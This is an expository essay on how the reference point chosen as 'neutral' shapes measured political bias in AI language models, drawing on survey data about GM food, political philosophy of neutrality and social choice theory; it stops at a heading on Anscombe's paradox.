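# Choosing the reference point that counts as neutral when specifying an AI model's values

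## Why measuring bias requires a reference point

People ask chatbots, which run on large language models, about abortion, immigration, taxes and food safety, and the answers sometimes favour one side. Critics call this bias, and researchers have built tests that express it as a number. Every such number is the difference between where the model stands and where the tester thinks an unbiased model would stand. The latter is the reference point, meaning the position, distribution or rule from which a departure counts as bias.

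### How a language model comes to express positions

A model acquires its opinions through training, which starts with a very large body of text, much of it from web pages and books. In this first stage, called pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After enough pretraining, the model can complete "Genetically modified food is" with "safe" or "dangerous", in proportions that depend on which texts the developers collected and what came earlier in the passage. A collection with many toxicology textbooks will give different proportions from one with many organic gardening forums.

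A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions helpfully, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more responses to the same request, and a person marks the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Through this training, the language model picks up the raters' preferences on contested questions, including any preference for hedging.

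Raters need instructions, and many developers also write longer documents, known as specifications or constitutions, that describe when the model should take a side, lay out several views, or decline. People or other models then grade responses against the document. The specification is the only stage where someone is likely to write down what neutral means. The choice of training texts and raters also determines part of what counts as neutral, usually without anyone stating it.

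Fisher, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, trace bias to the training data, the algorithms and users' interactions with the system. They define political neutrality as the absence of bias, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. This definition also needs a reference point, because a model can be biased only relative to one, just as a train can be late only relative to a timetable.

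### Measured bias, and the three choices behind it

Take a set of $n$ questions, and call each one an item. Put the possible answers to item $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, with one side's answer at 0 and the other side's at 1. Let $m_i$ be the model's position on that scale and $r_i$ the position of the reference point. The measured bias on the item is the signed gap $m_i - r_i$, and over the whole set it is the average:

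$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - r_i)$$

If 0 is the left-wing answer and 1 is the right-wing answer, a positive $B$ means the model is to the right of the reference point. Before calculating $B$, the tester has to choose an instrument, a distance measure and a reference point.

The instrument, meaning the set of questions or tasks, can matter a great deal. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examines one model in two ways. A probe, which is a classifier applied to the model's internal activity, put almost all of its scores slightly on the Republican side, clustered around 0.169 where the dividing line was 0. Yet the model's written answers to all 84 prompts were balanced and covered several perspectives. Earlier studies, which typically used forced-choice questions such as agree or disagree, had reported that language models lean left. The paper suggests that this lean may come from the format,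 since a respondent who has to tick one box cannot give a balanced answer. That explanation is plausible but not yet demonstrated, and it rests on a single model. Instruments also disagreed in Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), where a policy questionnaire and real Swiss referendums gave different results.

The distance measure is the rule for turning gaps into a score. Signed gaps can cancel. A model that stands 0.4 above the reference point on taxes and 0.4 below it on immigration has $B = 0$, while the average of its absolute gaps, $|m_i - r_i|$, is 0.4. The model has no overall lean, but it is far from the reference point on both issues. Some researchers doubt that any single number is enough. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that neutrality "does not admit a single scalar definition" and instead uses editorial standards, drawn from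 interviews with senior experts, to reach a yes-or-no verdict of approximate neutrality. These standards are still a reference point, but they are a rule, whereas the reference point in the formula above is a position.

The reference point is often built into the instrument, where a reader can easily miss it. The Political Compass is an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, and a model's "lean" is its displacement from the origin, where the axes cross. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds most of the larger instruction-trained models displaced towards the libertarian left. It also warns against reading much into a score near the origin, which may reflect noise rather than moderation, because under its test design a model that ignores the content of the questions also ends up there.

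Other tests locate the centre between two extremes. The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) supply one left-wing and one right-wing sample answer, and a response scores 3 out of 5, "balanced", if it falls between them. If the right-wing sample were milder, the midpoint would move left, and an unchanged response could score as right-wing. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked four families of models for neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centre-leaning outlets, then compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage. Most summaries were about equally similar to both, and the researchers judged the models neutral in most cases. This doesn't contradict the libertarian-left result from the Political Compass, because the two tests use different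 tasks and different centres.

### What happens when the reference point moves

Suppose a tester keeps the instrument and the signed average but replaces each $r_i$ with a new value $r'_i$. Writing $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{r}'$ for the averages of the old and new values, the new score is

$$B' = B + (\bar{r} - \bar{r}')$$

The term in brackets doesn't depend on the model, so every model's score shifts by the same amount, and the differences between models and their order from left to right stay the same. But the sign of a score can change. For example, a model at 0.6 on a single left-right item scores +0.1 against a reference point of 0.5, which means it leans right. With the same answers, it scores −0.05 against a reference point of 0.65, which means it leans left.

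When models are ranked by absolute distance from a reference point, the order can depend on where that point is. If one model scores 0.4 and another 0.7, a reference point of 0.5 gives distances of 0.1 and 0.2, so the model at 0.4 is less biased. A reference point of 0.65 gives distances of 0.25 and 0.05, so the model at 0.7 is less biased. The order flips when the reference point crosses 0.55, the midpoint between the models. Claims that one model is "less biased" than another usually refer to absolute distance, so they can depend on the reference point, while claims that one model is "further left" than another do not.

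Even saying that one model is further left than another requires a single axis and answers from every model to the same items. If one model declines a third of the questions and the tester drops those from its average, the models no longer share the same $\bar{r}$, so a new reference point can shift their scores by different amounts.

### The main candidates

Five reference points come up most often. The median voter is the voter with as many others on one side as on the other when positions can be ordered along one line, and a theorem in social choice theory gives reasons why parties might converge there. Expert consensus is the view that most qualified specialists on a question share. The global population means the opinions of people in all countries, combined by some stated weighting. A balanced corpus is a body of text in which opposing viewpoints appear in equal or other fixed proportions,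 and a model is neutral by this standard if it reproduces those proportions. Refusal means declining to answer, rather than answering with several viewpoints. Its use as a reference point is already disputed, since refusing to engage with a requested perspective is a failure of neutrality under the experts' standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*.

Recent tests also use two rules that don't specify a position on the issue. Under equal approval, a response is neutral if opposing groups approve of it equally and as strongly as possible. Under equal treatment, a model is neutral if it handles two mirror-image requests alike, such as a request for an essay supporting a policy and a request for one opposing it.

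### One question, five reference points

One American polling organisation has asked the US public, scientists and people in 20 places around the world nearly the same question about whether genetically modified (GM) food is safe to eat. Its results provide real figures for comparing a model with most of the candidate reference points. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers and, over many repetitions, answers "safe" 90% of the time.

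Pew Research Center's *General Public Science Survey Topline* (2015) reports two surveys from 2014. In August, 37% of 2,002 US adults said GM foods were generally safe and 57% said they were generally unsafe. In September and October, 88% of 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said they were safe and 11% said they were unsafe. This 51-point gap in the share answering "safe" was the largest of the 13 differences between scientists and the public that Pew drew from the surveys. Pew's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) covers interviews in 20 places from October 2019 to March 2020. Across those places, a median of 13% said GM foods were safe, 48% said they were unsafe, and 37% said they didn't know enough to say.

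| Reference point | Stand-in | Share answering "safe" | Gap for a model at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | US adults, 2014 | 37% | +53 points |
| Expert consensus | AAAS members, 2014 | 88% | +2 points |
| Global population | Median of 20 places, 2019–20 | 13% | +77 points |
| Balanced corpus | Equal text on each side | 50% by construction | +40 points |
| Refusal | No answer | None | No number |

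The same answers can be almost unbiased or heavily biased, depending on which row of the table is used. Refusal doesn't fit in the table. A tester could count how often the model answers when it should have declined, but that count doesn't show the direction of the bias, so a model that answered "unsafe" 90% of the time would get the same result.

The figures are also less comparable than they look in the columns. In 2014, just before the food questions, interviewers told the public that scientists can change the genes of some crops and animals to make them grow faster or resist pests and disease, but the scientists' questionnaire did not include this statement. The public also answered by telephone and the scientists online, according to Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society*.

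The later survey added "or do you not know enough about this to say?" to the question. In Pew Research Center's *International Science Survey 2019-2020* (2020), 27% of US adults said safe, 38% said unsafe, and 33% took the new option. Using that survey for the US row widens the model's gap from 53 points to 63. The extra option probably accounts for the whole fall in the share answering "safe", rather than any loss of confidence in GM food, because among people who gave an opinion that share was 39% in 2014 and 42% in 2019–20. In another Pew Research Center survey that offered Americans an explicit way to say they were unsure, 26% took it. Leaving these people out is also a choice about the reference point, and it matters because it would discard half the sample in Japan and the Netherlands.

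There is a second problem with the US row. A share of the public is not the position of the median voter. When there are only two answers, the median person is simply someone in the majority, and in 2014 the majority said "unsafe". That puts the reference point at 0 and the gap at +90. With the later wording, if "don't know enough" sits between the other two answers, the median American is a person who doesn't know enough to say. (These are samples of adults, too, and not of voters.)

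The figure in the scientists' row depends on which scientists were asked. Pew Research Center's *2014 Survey of AAAS Members* (2016) explains that AAAS membership is open to all and spans every scientific field, so the sample includes physicists and social scientists as well as biologists. Of the members contacted, 18.8% completed the survey. Someone who wants the specialists' verdict might prefer the 2016 report of the US National Academies, which, as Pew Research Center notes, pointed to broad agreement among American experts that GM food is safe to eat. A single verdict leaves out the 12% of survey respondents who disagreed or gave no answer, so it puts the reference point at 100%. The model, at 90%, then scores −10, which means it is too sceptical of GM food. Either reference point could fairly be called "expert consensus", but the model's score is positive against 88% and negative against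 100%.

The 13% in the global row is the median across 20 places, so Singapore counts as much as India. The share answering "safe" ranged from 7% in Brazil to 31% in Australia. It was 26% in India, which has about half of the 20 places' combined population, so weighting by population would raise the global figure. The 20 places don't include China or any African country, and weighting can't correct for that.

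### Measuring from a reference point and training towards one

A bias measurement describes how a model behaves, whereas an alignment target is the behaviour that training or a written specification aims to produce. A researcher can report that a model differs from the US public by 53 points on GM food without wanting to close the gap.

Closing the gap between a model's answers and the public's would be odd. A model trained to match the public's 2014 answers would tell about two users in five, at random, that GM food is safe and tell the rest that it isn't. A 50% target taken from a balanced corpus would make the two answers equally likely. In a population, these percentages describe disagreement between people, but in a single model they describe inconsistency. A developer might reasonably want the model to mention the disagreement in every answer instead, but a forced choice between "safe"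 and "unsafe" wouldn't measure that.

A bias score can also rise when training succeeds. Suppose a specification requires the model to follow the scientific consensus on food safety, and after training the model answers "safe" every time. Its bias relative to the US public of 2014 is now +63, 10 points higher than before. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the public is the right reference point for a question about toxicology, which the score can't show. If the developer then trains the model to lower the score, the tester's reference point becomes the alignment target, even if nobody argued that it should be.

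## Philosophical and legal arguments about neutral baselines

Political philosophers were debating neutrality long before chatbots existed. They asked whether a government should favour some of its citizens' ideas of a good life over others, and how anyone could tell if it did. They usually call a reference point a "baseline", and they disagree about whether any baseline is neutral.

### Four senses of neutrality

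Philosophers use "conception of the good" for a person's idea of what makes a life worthwhile, such as a religion or a devotion to sport. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), describes policymaking as an intention that leads to a policy, which then has effects. A government can be partial at any of these stages, which gives four senses of neutrality:

- Neutrality of aim: the state breaks it by adopting a policy in order to make one conception of the good more or less successful.
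- Neutrality of justification: the state breaks it when its fundamental reason for a policy is a judgment about the value of a particular conception.
- Neutrality of effects: the state breaks it when a policy makes one conception more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and nothing else it does evens this out.
- Neutrality of treatment: the state breaks it when its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others.

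John Rawls described something close to neutrality of aim. In a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, he wrote that neutrality may mean the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. Joseph Raz set a stricter test, which *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) explains and defends. Under Raz's test, a neutral party helps or hinders both sides equally, and chooses its action because it affects them equally.

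Patten gives an example of a policy that is neutral in some senses but not others. A local authority owns a field and has always banned team sports there. It now lets any group book the field for the team sport of its choice. Many residents want to play softball, and only a handful want to play cricket. The authority isn't trying to promote either sport and hasn't judged one to be better, so the policy is neutral in aim and justification. Both groups get the same right to book, so it is also neutral in treatment. But its effects are unequal, because the softball players now have games and the cricketers still can't raise two teams. To even out the effects, the authority would have to give cricket extra help, such as paying to bring in players from the next town, and then it would no longer treat the two sports alike.

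How we judge the policy's effects also depends on the reference point. The new policy helped softball compared with the old ban, but if the baseline is an open field, which residents might expect of public land, it only removed an obstacle.

Patten introduces neutrality of treatment because the older senses give odd results. A government could establish an official church only to make citizens respect the state, with no view on whether the religion is true. This would be neutral in justification, even though an official church is a textbook case of partiality. Neutrality of effects is too strict, since almost every policy fails it. Even basic liberties put dull and unpopular ways of life at a disadvantage, because people are free to leave them.

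Neutrality of treatment can be hard to judge because it requires measuring how much help each side gets without looking at the results. This is easy with money. If a government taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%, the treatment is unequal even if nobody changes their behaviour. A chatbot's help varies in several ways, including length, effort and willingness to argue a case, and a model could be even-handed in one and lopsided in another. It could also help both parties' campaigners equally well and still shift votes, if one party's campaigners use it more.

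### The status quo as a reference point

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. According to Reason's *Lochner and Liberty*, New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 had barred bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week, and the justices ruled 5 to 4 that this violated liberty of contract. Critics often say that the judges overrode elected legislators. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different criticism in his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy", which has become a standard reference for arguments about baselines.

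*Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) summarises Sunstein as arguing that the justices saw the market under common law as part of nature. Common law is the body of rules, including those on property and contract, that judges have built up case by case. Against that baseline, a limit on working hours counted as interference, but the absence of one did not. But the state also makes and enforces contract law. If a bakery owner and a baker are already bargaining under rules that the government upholds, the Bakeshop Act replaced one legal rule with another, and the absence of an hours limit needs defending as much as the limit does.

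In *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein (1993) extended the criticism to constitutional law in general. He said it treats the status quo as neutral and any departure from it as partisan, which he called "status quo neutrality". The status quo here includes existing property, income, legal entitlements and preferences. He said that it needs reasons like anything else, not that it is always wrong.

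A language model can make the same mistake without expressing an opinion. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. If the model replies that the current allocation is 30%, the reply is factual, but the user may take it as an endorsement of 30%. A model that treats the status quo as neutral might also describe a higher minimum wage as an intervention and ask its supporters for evidence, but not ask for any from people who want to keep the current wage.

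The default also changes with place and time. Tax-funded health care for everyone is the status quo in Britain but would be a large change in the United States. If $r_i$ is set at current law, the measured bias $m_i - r_i$ can make the same answer count as neutral in Britain and partisan in the United States. When a legislature changes the law, $r_i$ changes immediately, even if nobody has made a new argument. A model trained on older text may still treat the repealed law as normal.

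Bernstein disputes Sunstein's history. He argues that the justices did not regard common law as part of nature, did not set out to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, and did not abandon *Lochner* because they noticed a mistake about baselines. By the time Bernstein wrote, four sitting justices had accepted Sunstein's account. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) granted that his article was "not a work of legal history" and called Bernstein's work valuable. But he maintained that the Court's use of common-law baselines was closely connected to its narrow view of the police power, a state's general power to regulate for health, safety and welfare. The logical point about reference points would hold even if no judge in 1905 had made the error.

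Bennett, in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes* (1994), raises a more serious problem for anyone choosing a reference point. Sunstein wants "reason" to replace the status quo but never defines what counts as a reason, so two people could reach different baselines. Bennett also finds that Sunstein himself relies on the status quo. Sunstein supports extensive regulation of broadcasters but only mild regulation of newspapers, which is roughly how American law already treated them. He also defends existing property on the grounds that stability lets people plan, invest and stay independent of the state.

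That defence of property gives a reason, as Sunstein demands. It doesn't transfer well to chatbots, because nobody's savings or independence depend on a model treating a 30% schools budget as normal. Users need to know current law and can check it, which are good reasons for a model to report it accurately but don't justify counting every departure from it as bias.

### Why Fisher and colleagues call neutrality impossible

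Fisher and colleagues argue against perfect neutrality on the grounds that wanting an impartial system means valuing tolerance and civility, both of which some political views reject. They add that moderate views are also political positions, with opponents on either side, so a model that always takes the middle view is taking a position.

They draw here on Iwasa, who puts a related point in numbers. Suppose two people want −4 and 6 units of some good. A state that supplies 1 unit is equally far from both. If a third person arrives who wants exactly 1, the state is now favouring that person, and no other amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could approach equal distance by supplying an absurd amount, such as 1,000. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are nearly equal in proportion. In absolute terms they are less equal than before, since the largest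 and smallest differ by 10, compared with 5 when the state supplied 1. By either measure, equal distance is a poor definition of neutrality, because it ignores how far the state is from what anyone wants. (The standard of equal approval avoids this by also requiring approval to be as high as possible.)

The next claim is that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Iwasa repeats an example that Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children ask their father to support them in a quarrel, he refuses to get involved, and the older, stronger child wins. Fisher and colleagues would say that the father's inaction wasn't neutral. Raz concluded instead that the father was neutral but unfair, so neutrality and fairness must be different things. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the father treated the children alike but the effects were unequal. The claim is therefore a good objection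 to the view that refusing to answer has neutral effects, but a much weaker one to the view that refusing treats both sides equally.

Patten takes the objection seriously and grants that a bystander who lets a strong person attack a weak one can hardly claim to be impartial. But if neutrality required equal success, the local authority would have to bring cricket up to the level of softball, and he thinks most people would find that unreasonable. They expect people with unusual tastes to accept some of the consequences, provided everyone has a fair share of resources. Patten admits that this answer depends on a wider theory of justice concerned with what people receive rather than how well their lives then go. De Vries (2020) also opposes evening out advantages in the name of neutrality, although he accepts that states can't avoid giving unequal advantages.

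In Raz's second example, it is hard to decide what counts as inaction. Uruguay had no commercial relations with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose it could have supplied something useful to both but scarce in only one. If withholding the supplies hindered the country that lacked them, Uruguay would have had to start trading to remain neutral. Yet starting to send militarily useful goods to one side would ordinarily count as a breach of neutrality. Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, replied that the answer depends on what the two countries could rationally expect, since each went to war with some idea of who its suppliers were. Iwasa objects that expectations vary with people's assumptions.

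Sadurski's test is easier to apply to a chatbot. If a chatbot answers fifty of a user's questions and then refuses to answer one about abortion, the user has lost something they could reasonably expect. The refusal is more like a regular supplier cutting off a customer than like Uruguay staying out of a distant war.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and true intentions are hidden. This argument applies to neutrality of aim, justification and effects, but not to neutrality of treatment. A tester can send a model the same request from opposing sides thousands of times and compare the answers, without knowing what the developers intended or how an election turned out.

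Their remaining reasons are technical. Training introduces biases, and a model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer to a particular user.

They then turn to approximation, quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But according to Iwasa, Raz argued that a state can't even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. The two statements are compatible if degrees of neutrality exist only once someone has fixed the reference point. Retraining that brings a model closer to one reference point can take it further from another, so whether the model has become more neutral depends on which reference point is right.

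### Eight approximations and what they cost

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Four apply to a single response, three to a whole system, and one to all the AI systems in use. They rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (the user's freedom to get the information they choose).

| Technique | How it works | Criteria it fails | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
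| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Utility, user agency | Frustrates users, and could keep a minority from learning its rights |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Clarity, user agency | A bare fact can hint at an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views can look credible |
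| Output transparency | The model labels a biased response as biased | Safety, fairness | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The model responds alike whatever the user's identity or the topic's politics | User agency | No personalisation, and a bias common to all answers can remain |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own bias | Safety, fairness | Reinforces what users already think |
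| System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases and their sources | Safety, fairness | Users can be influenced even when they know about the bias |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases compete | Safety, clarity | Contradictory answers confuse users, and unsafe systems can spread |

Uniform neutrality meets four of the five criteria, and the other techniques meet three each. No technique provides both safety and user agency. These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and a different set of criteria could rank a different technique first.

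The eight techniques also have different goals, although calling them all "approximations" suggests a shared one. Uniform neutrality gives a socialist and a conservative the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives each the answer they lean towards, so a developer who improves on one will usually do worse on the other. The two kinds of transparency don't reduce bias, because a model could carry an accurate label and still be as far from any reference point as before.

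Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers choose between techniques for approximating neutrality according to the question, for instance with a decision tree. A question such as "Where can I vote?" needs no approximation, because it has a correct answer. They say a fixed procedure will struggle when people disagree about which branch of the tree applies, as they do for the question of whether human activity causes climate change. As an alternative, they describe letting users' preferred responses guide the model, which adapts better but can favour the majority.

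### Whether every reference point is equally arbitrary

According to Iwasa, Raz argues that base lines always conflict and that there are "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others". If that were true, a developer might as well choose at random between the median voter and expert consensus. Iwasa supports the sceptical side by citing the legal scholar Michael Perry, who argues that any justification for neutral politics has to favour some idea of what politics is for, so it can't itself be neutral.

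Perry may be right, but a reason can be good without being neutral. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that it follows from other values that aren't claimed to be neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to remain friends with Sweden. Its reason would be partial, but it would still be neutral in the dispute. Waldron (1998), in *Neutrality, Political*, likewise suggests that liberals could accept that their neutrality is superficial compared with the values behind it. On this view, a reference point is justified if it serves a worthwhile purpose, even if that purpose isn't neutral.

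Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* by asking what neutrality is for. Drawing on research on mediation, they answer that it maintains legitimacy and trust on both sides of a conflict. They also observe that researchers who measure models against the zero point of a political questionnaire, or against the spread of public opinion, haven't argued that either baseline is neutral.

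Once the purpose is settled, some reference points are plainly better than others. If the aim is a source of information that both sides trust, there is little reason to use the origin of the Political Compass, because people's trust doesn't depend on where the questionnaire's designers put the zero. If the aim is to tell people whether a food is safe, expert consensus is better than a corpus with equal amounts of text on each side.

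Stray and colleagues also appeal to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules without knowing what position in society they will have. Someone who didn't know which side of the abortion debate they would be on could readily agree that a model should help both sides equally well. They would have less reason to accept current law as the reference point, since they might turn out to oppose it.

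This doesn't produce one correct reference point. Two developers might train different answers about GM food, one because it wants both sides to trust the model and the other because it wants the model to follow the toxicologists, and each could defend its choice. But they would be arguing about whether trust or accuracy matters more, and people can give reasons for either answer. The impossibility argument shows that a developer can't avoid that question by calling the reference point neutral.

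Some views may not be owed neutrality. In Patten's account, the state should be neutral because people deserve a fair opportunity to live by their own values. Someone whose values deny others that opportunity can't consistently demand it for themselves. Fisher and colleagues made a similar choice when they tested models with opinion questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wanted direct answers, and counted presenting several viewpoints as a fault only because they had already decided that universal rights aren't an open question. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in 16.7%. The researchers call their desired answers subjective. They also used GPT-4o to label the responses, and found 75% agreement when people checked a small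 sample.

Another gap is that some reasons for government neutrality apply less directly to companies. Patten objects to a town taxing everyone to build an expensive lacrosse ground, because people who don't care for lacrosse lose money they could have spent on their own pursuits. He says this reason for neutrality doesn't apply in the same way to private individuals. Fisher and colleagues say the principles also apply to AI developers, but a developer can't tax anyone, so Patten's reason doesn't carry over unchanged. The argument from trust applies more readily to developers, because it depends on how many people rely on a system rather than on who runs it.

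### When neutrality is the wrong aim

Raz did not regret the impossibility of neutrality. He was a perfectionist, meaning he thought the state should help people live better lives. In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Wall explains how Raz combined this view with liberalism. Even Patten, who defends neutrality, treats it as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh. He thinks a small subsidy could be justified if it would save opera from disappearing, even though it would be slightly unfair to people who dislike opera.

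Fisher and colleagues list several arguments against neutrality in AI. Users may prefer models that share their opinions, American companies have free-speech rights, and a model that presents every viewpoint can overwhelm its readers. The first argument is weak because people may also prefer flattery, and a company's right to publish a biased model doesn't show that it should publish one. Their best argument is that the quality of evidence can differ between political viewpoints. A model that must treat both sides alike may then have to include misinformation from one of them, and it will mislead people about how strong the evidence is.

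That objection applies to questions of fact. Stray and colleagues limit their definition of neutrality to policy questions that depend on values, so it covers whether to have a carbon tax but not whether the climate is changing. The distinction helps, but users' questions don't always fit it. Someone who asks whether a carbon tax is worth it wants both a prediction and a value judgment, and a model can be firm about the evidence while being even-handed about the value judgment.

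Stray and colleagues argue that the public needs some widely used AI systems that people on all sides trust. They don't think every system should be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for systems built for advocacy. They also leave open whether the widely trusted systems must be neutral, because research on conflict has found that a mediator with close ties to the conflict can sometimes be effective. A model with an openly stated political view might likewise earn the trust of people who disagree with that view.

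## What social choice theory says about finding a centre

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Anyone who wants to use "the centre of public opinion" as a reference point has to calculate it from individual opinions. Different calculations give different centres, and sometimes no position qualifies as one. RLHF also combines the preferences of many raters, so it acts as a voting rule even if its developers don't think of it that way.

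### What "neutrality" means in May's theorem

Voting theorists use the word "neutrality" too, but not for a middle position. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May considered votes between two options and asked which voting rules meet four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
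- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters swap ballots with each other.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and a tie turns into a win for it.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. With votes written as +1 and −1, his neutrality condition is $f(-v_1, \ldots, -v_n) = -f(v_1, \ldots, v_n)$, where $f$ is the voting rule.

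Neutrality in May's sense is a property of the rule, not of the result. If 51 of 100 voters want a carbon tax, majority rule delivers one and gives the other 49 nothing, yet the rule is neutral. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority to change the law is not neutral, because it favours the existing law. There can be good reasons for a rule like that, such as the presumption of innocence in a jury trial, but it needs a reason, as Sunstein also said of the status quo.

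Equal treatment is the closest of the reference points introduced earlier to May's condition. It requires that if a user swaps the two sides in a request, the model's response should swap as well. The median voter differs because it is a position on the issue.

### The median voter on a single line

The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 when majority voting picks out a centre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates his result with three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa bear prefers hot to warm and warm to cold. Mama bear has the opposite order. Baby bear likes warm best, then hot, then cold. Warm beats hot by two votes to one, because Mama and Baby prefer it, and beats cold by the same margin, because Papa and Baby prefer it.

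Black's theorem assumes that the options lie along one line, which here is temperature, and that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. This is because the median voter and everyone to the left prefer that point to any option on its right, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for options on its left.

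Single-peaked preferences are plausible for tax rates but not for every issue. A voter might want an army either to fight a war with full force or to leave at once, and think a limited campaign the worst choice, so that their preferences have a peak at each end. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) observe in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that many of the field's impossibility theorems no longer apply where the conditions do hold.

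With an even number of voters, the two middle voters may disagree. One solution, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980, is to add "phantom" voters whose positions the designer fixes in advance. If two people want tax rates of 20% and 60%, a phantom at 30% makes 30% the median, and a phantom at 50% makes it 50%. The designer can choose any rate between the two voters' positions, but not one outside that range.

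The median also minimises the total distance to all the voters. Suppose five voters want tax rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 100%. If the rate is 25%, two want a lower rate and three want a higher one. Raising it by one point brings it closer to three voters and takes it further from two, so the total distance falls by one point. The total keeps falling until the rate reaches 30%, the median.

If the aim is to minimise the total *squared* distance, the answer is the mean. For a rate $c$ and favourite rates $x_i$, the total is smallest where its slope is zero:

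$$\frac{d}{dc}\sum_i (x_i - c)^2 = -2\sum_i (x_i - c) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$$

In the example, the median is 30% and the mean is 40%. The distances from the median add up to 110, and those from the mean add up to 120. The squared distances add up to 5,500 from the median and 5,000 from the mean. Squaring gives more influence to people who are far away. If the person asking for 100% really wants 50%, the exaggeration has moved the mean from 30% to 40% but hasn't moved the median.

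So choosing how to measure distance can also determine which reference point counts as central. This is why the GM food example had two different gaps for the US public of 2014. The share answering "safe" is a mean, with "safe" counted as 1 and every other answer as 0, while the majority's answer is the median. A tester who compares a model with poll percentages has chosen the mean, perhaps without noticing.

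### Two issues and no centre

Political opinions rarely fit on one line. Suppose three voters are deciding how many billions to spend on health and on defence. Ana wants 2 for health and 2 for defence, Ben wants 8 and 2, and Cleo wants 5 and 8. Their preferred budgets form a triangle on a graph with health on one axis and defence on the other. Assume that each voter prefers whichever budget is closest to their own in straight-line distance.

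The median for health is 5 and the median for defence is 2, so the budget (5, 2) looks like the centre. The table gives each voter's distance from that budget and from two others.

| Budget (health, defence) | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| (6, 4) | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| (4, 5) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Ben and Cleo prefer (6, 4) to (5, 2). Ana and Cleo prefer (4, 5) to (6, 4). But Ana and Ben prefer (5, 2) to (4, 5), so the vote returns to (5, 2).

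Every other budget can also be beaten by a majority vote. No point lies on all three of the lines that form the triangle's sides, so any budget must be away from at least one of them. Moving the budget straight towards that line brings it closer to the two voters on that line, who are a majority.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a winning budget exists. With an odd number of voters who all have different favourites, the winning budget has to be one voter's favourite, and the other voters' favourites have to pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. If Cleo wanted 5 and 2, her budget would be directly between Ana's and Ben's and would beat every alternative. If she then asked for 2.1 on defence, every budget would lose to some other budget. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that, without a winning budget, a series of majority votes can lead from any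 budget to any other, including budgets that all three voters hate. Someone has to choose the alternatives and the order of the votes for this to happen, and real legislatures have procedures that make it hard. Still, the question of what the majority wants may have no answer when two issues are decided together.

A tester could ignore the head-to-head votes and take the median on each issue separately, as most comparisons with opinion polls in effect do. But this centre depends on how the pollster words the questions. Suppose the pollster asks how much to spend on health and defence in total, and how much more to spend on health than on defence, instead of asking about each separately. Ana's answers are 4 and 0, Ben's are 10 and 6, and Cleo's are 13 and −3. The medians are a total of 10 and a difference of 0, which means 5 each for health and defence. The median for defence has gone from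 2 to 5, although nobody has changed their mind.

The mean doesn't have this problem, since it is (5, 4) with either pair of questions. However, Ana and Ben both prefer (5, 3), and one voter can still shift the mean by exaggerating.

### Anscombe's paradox

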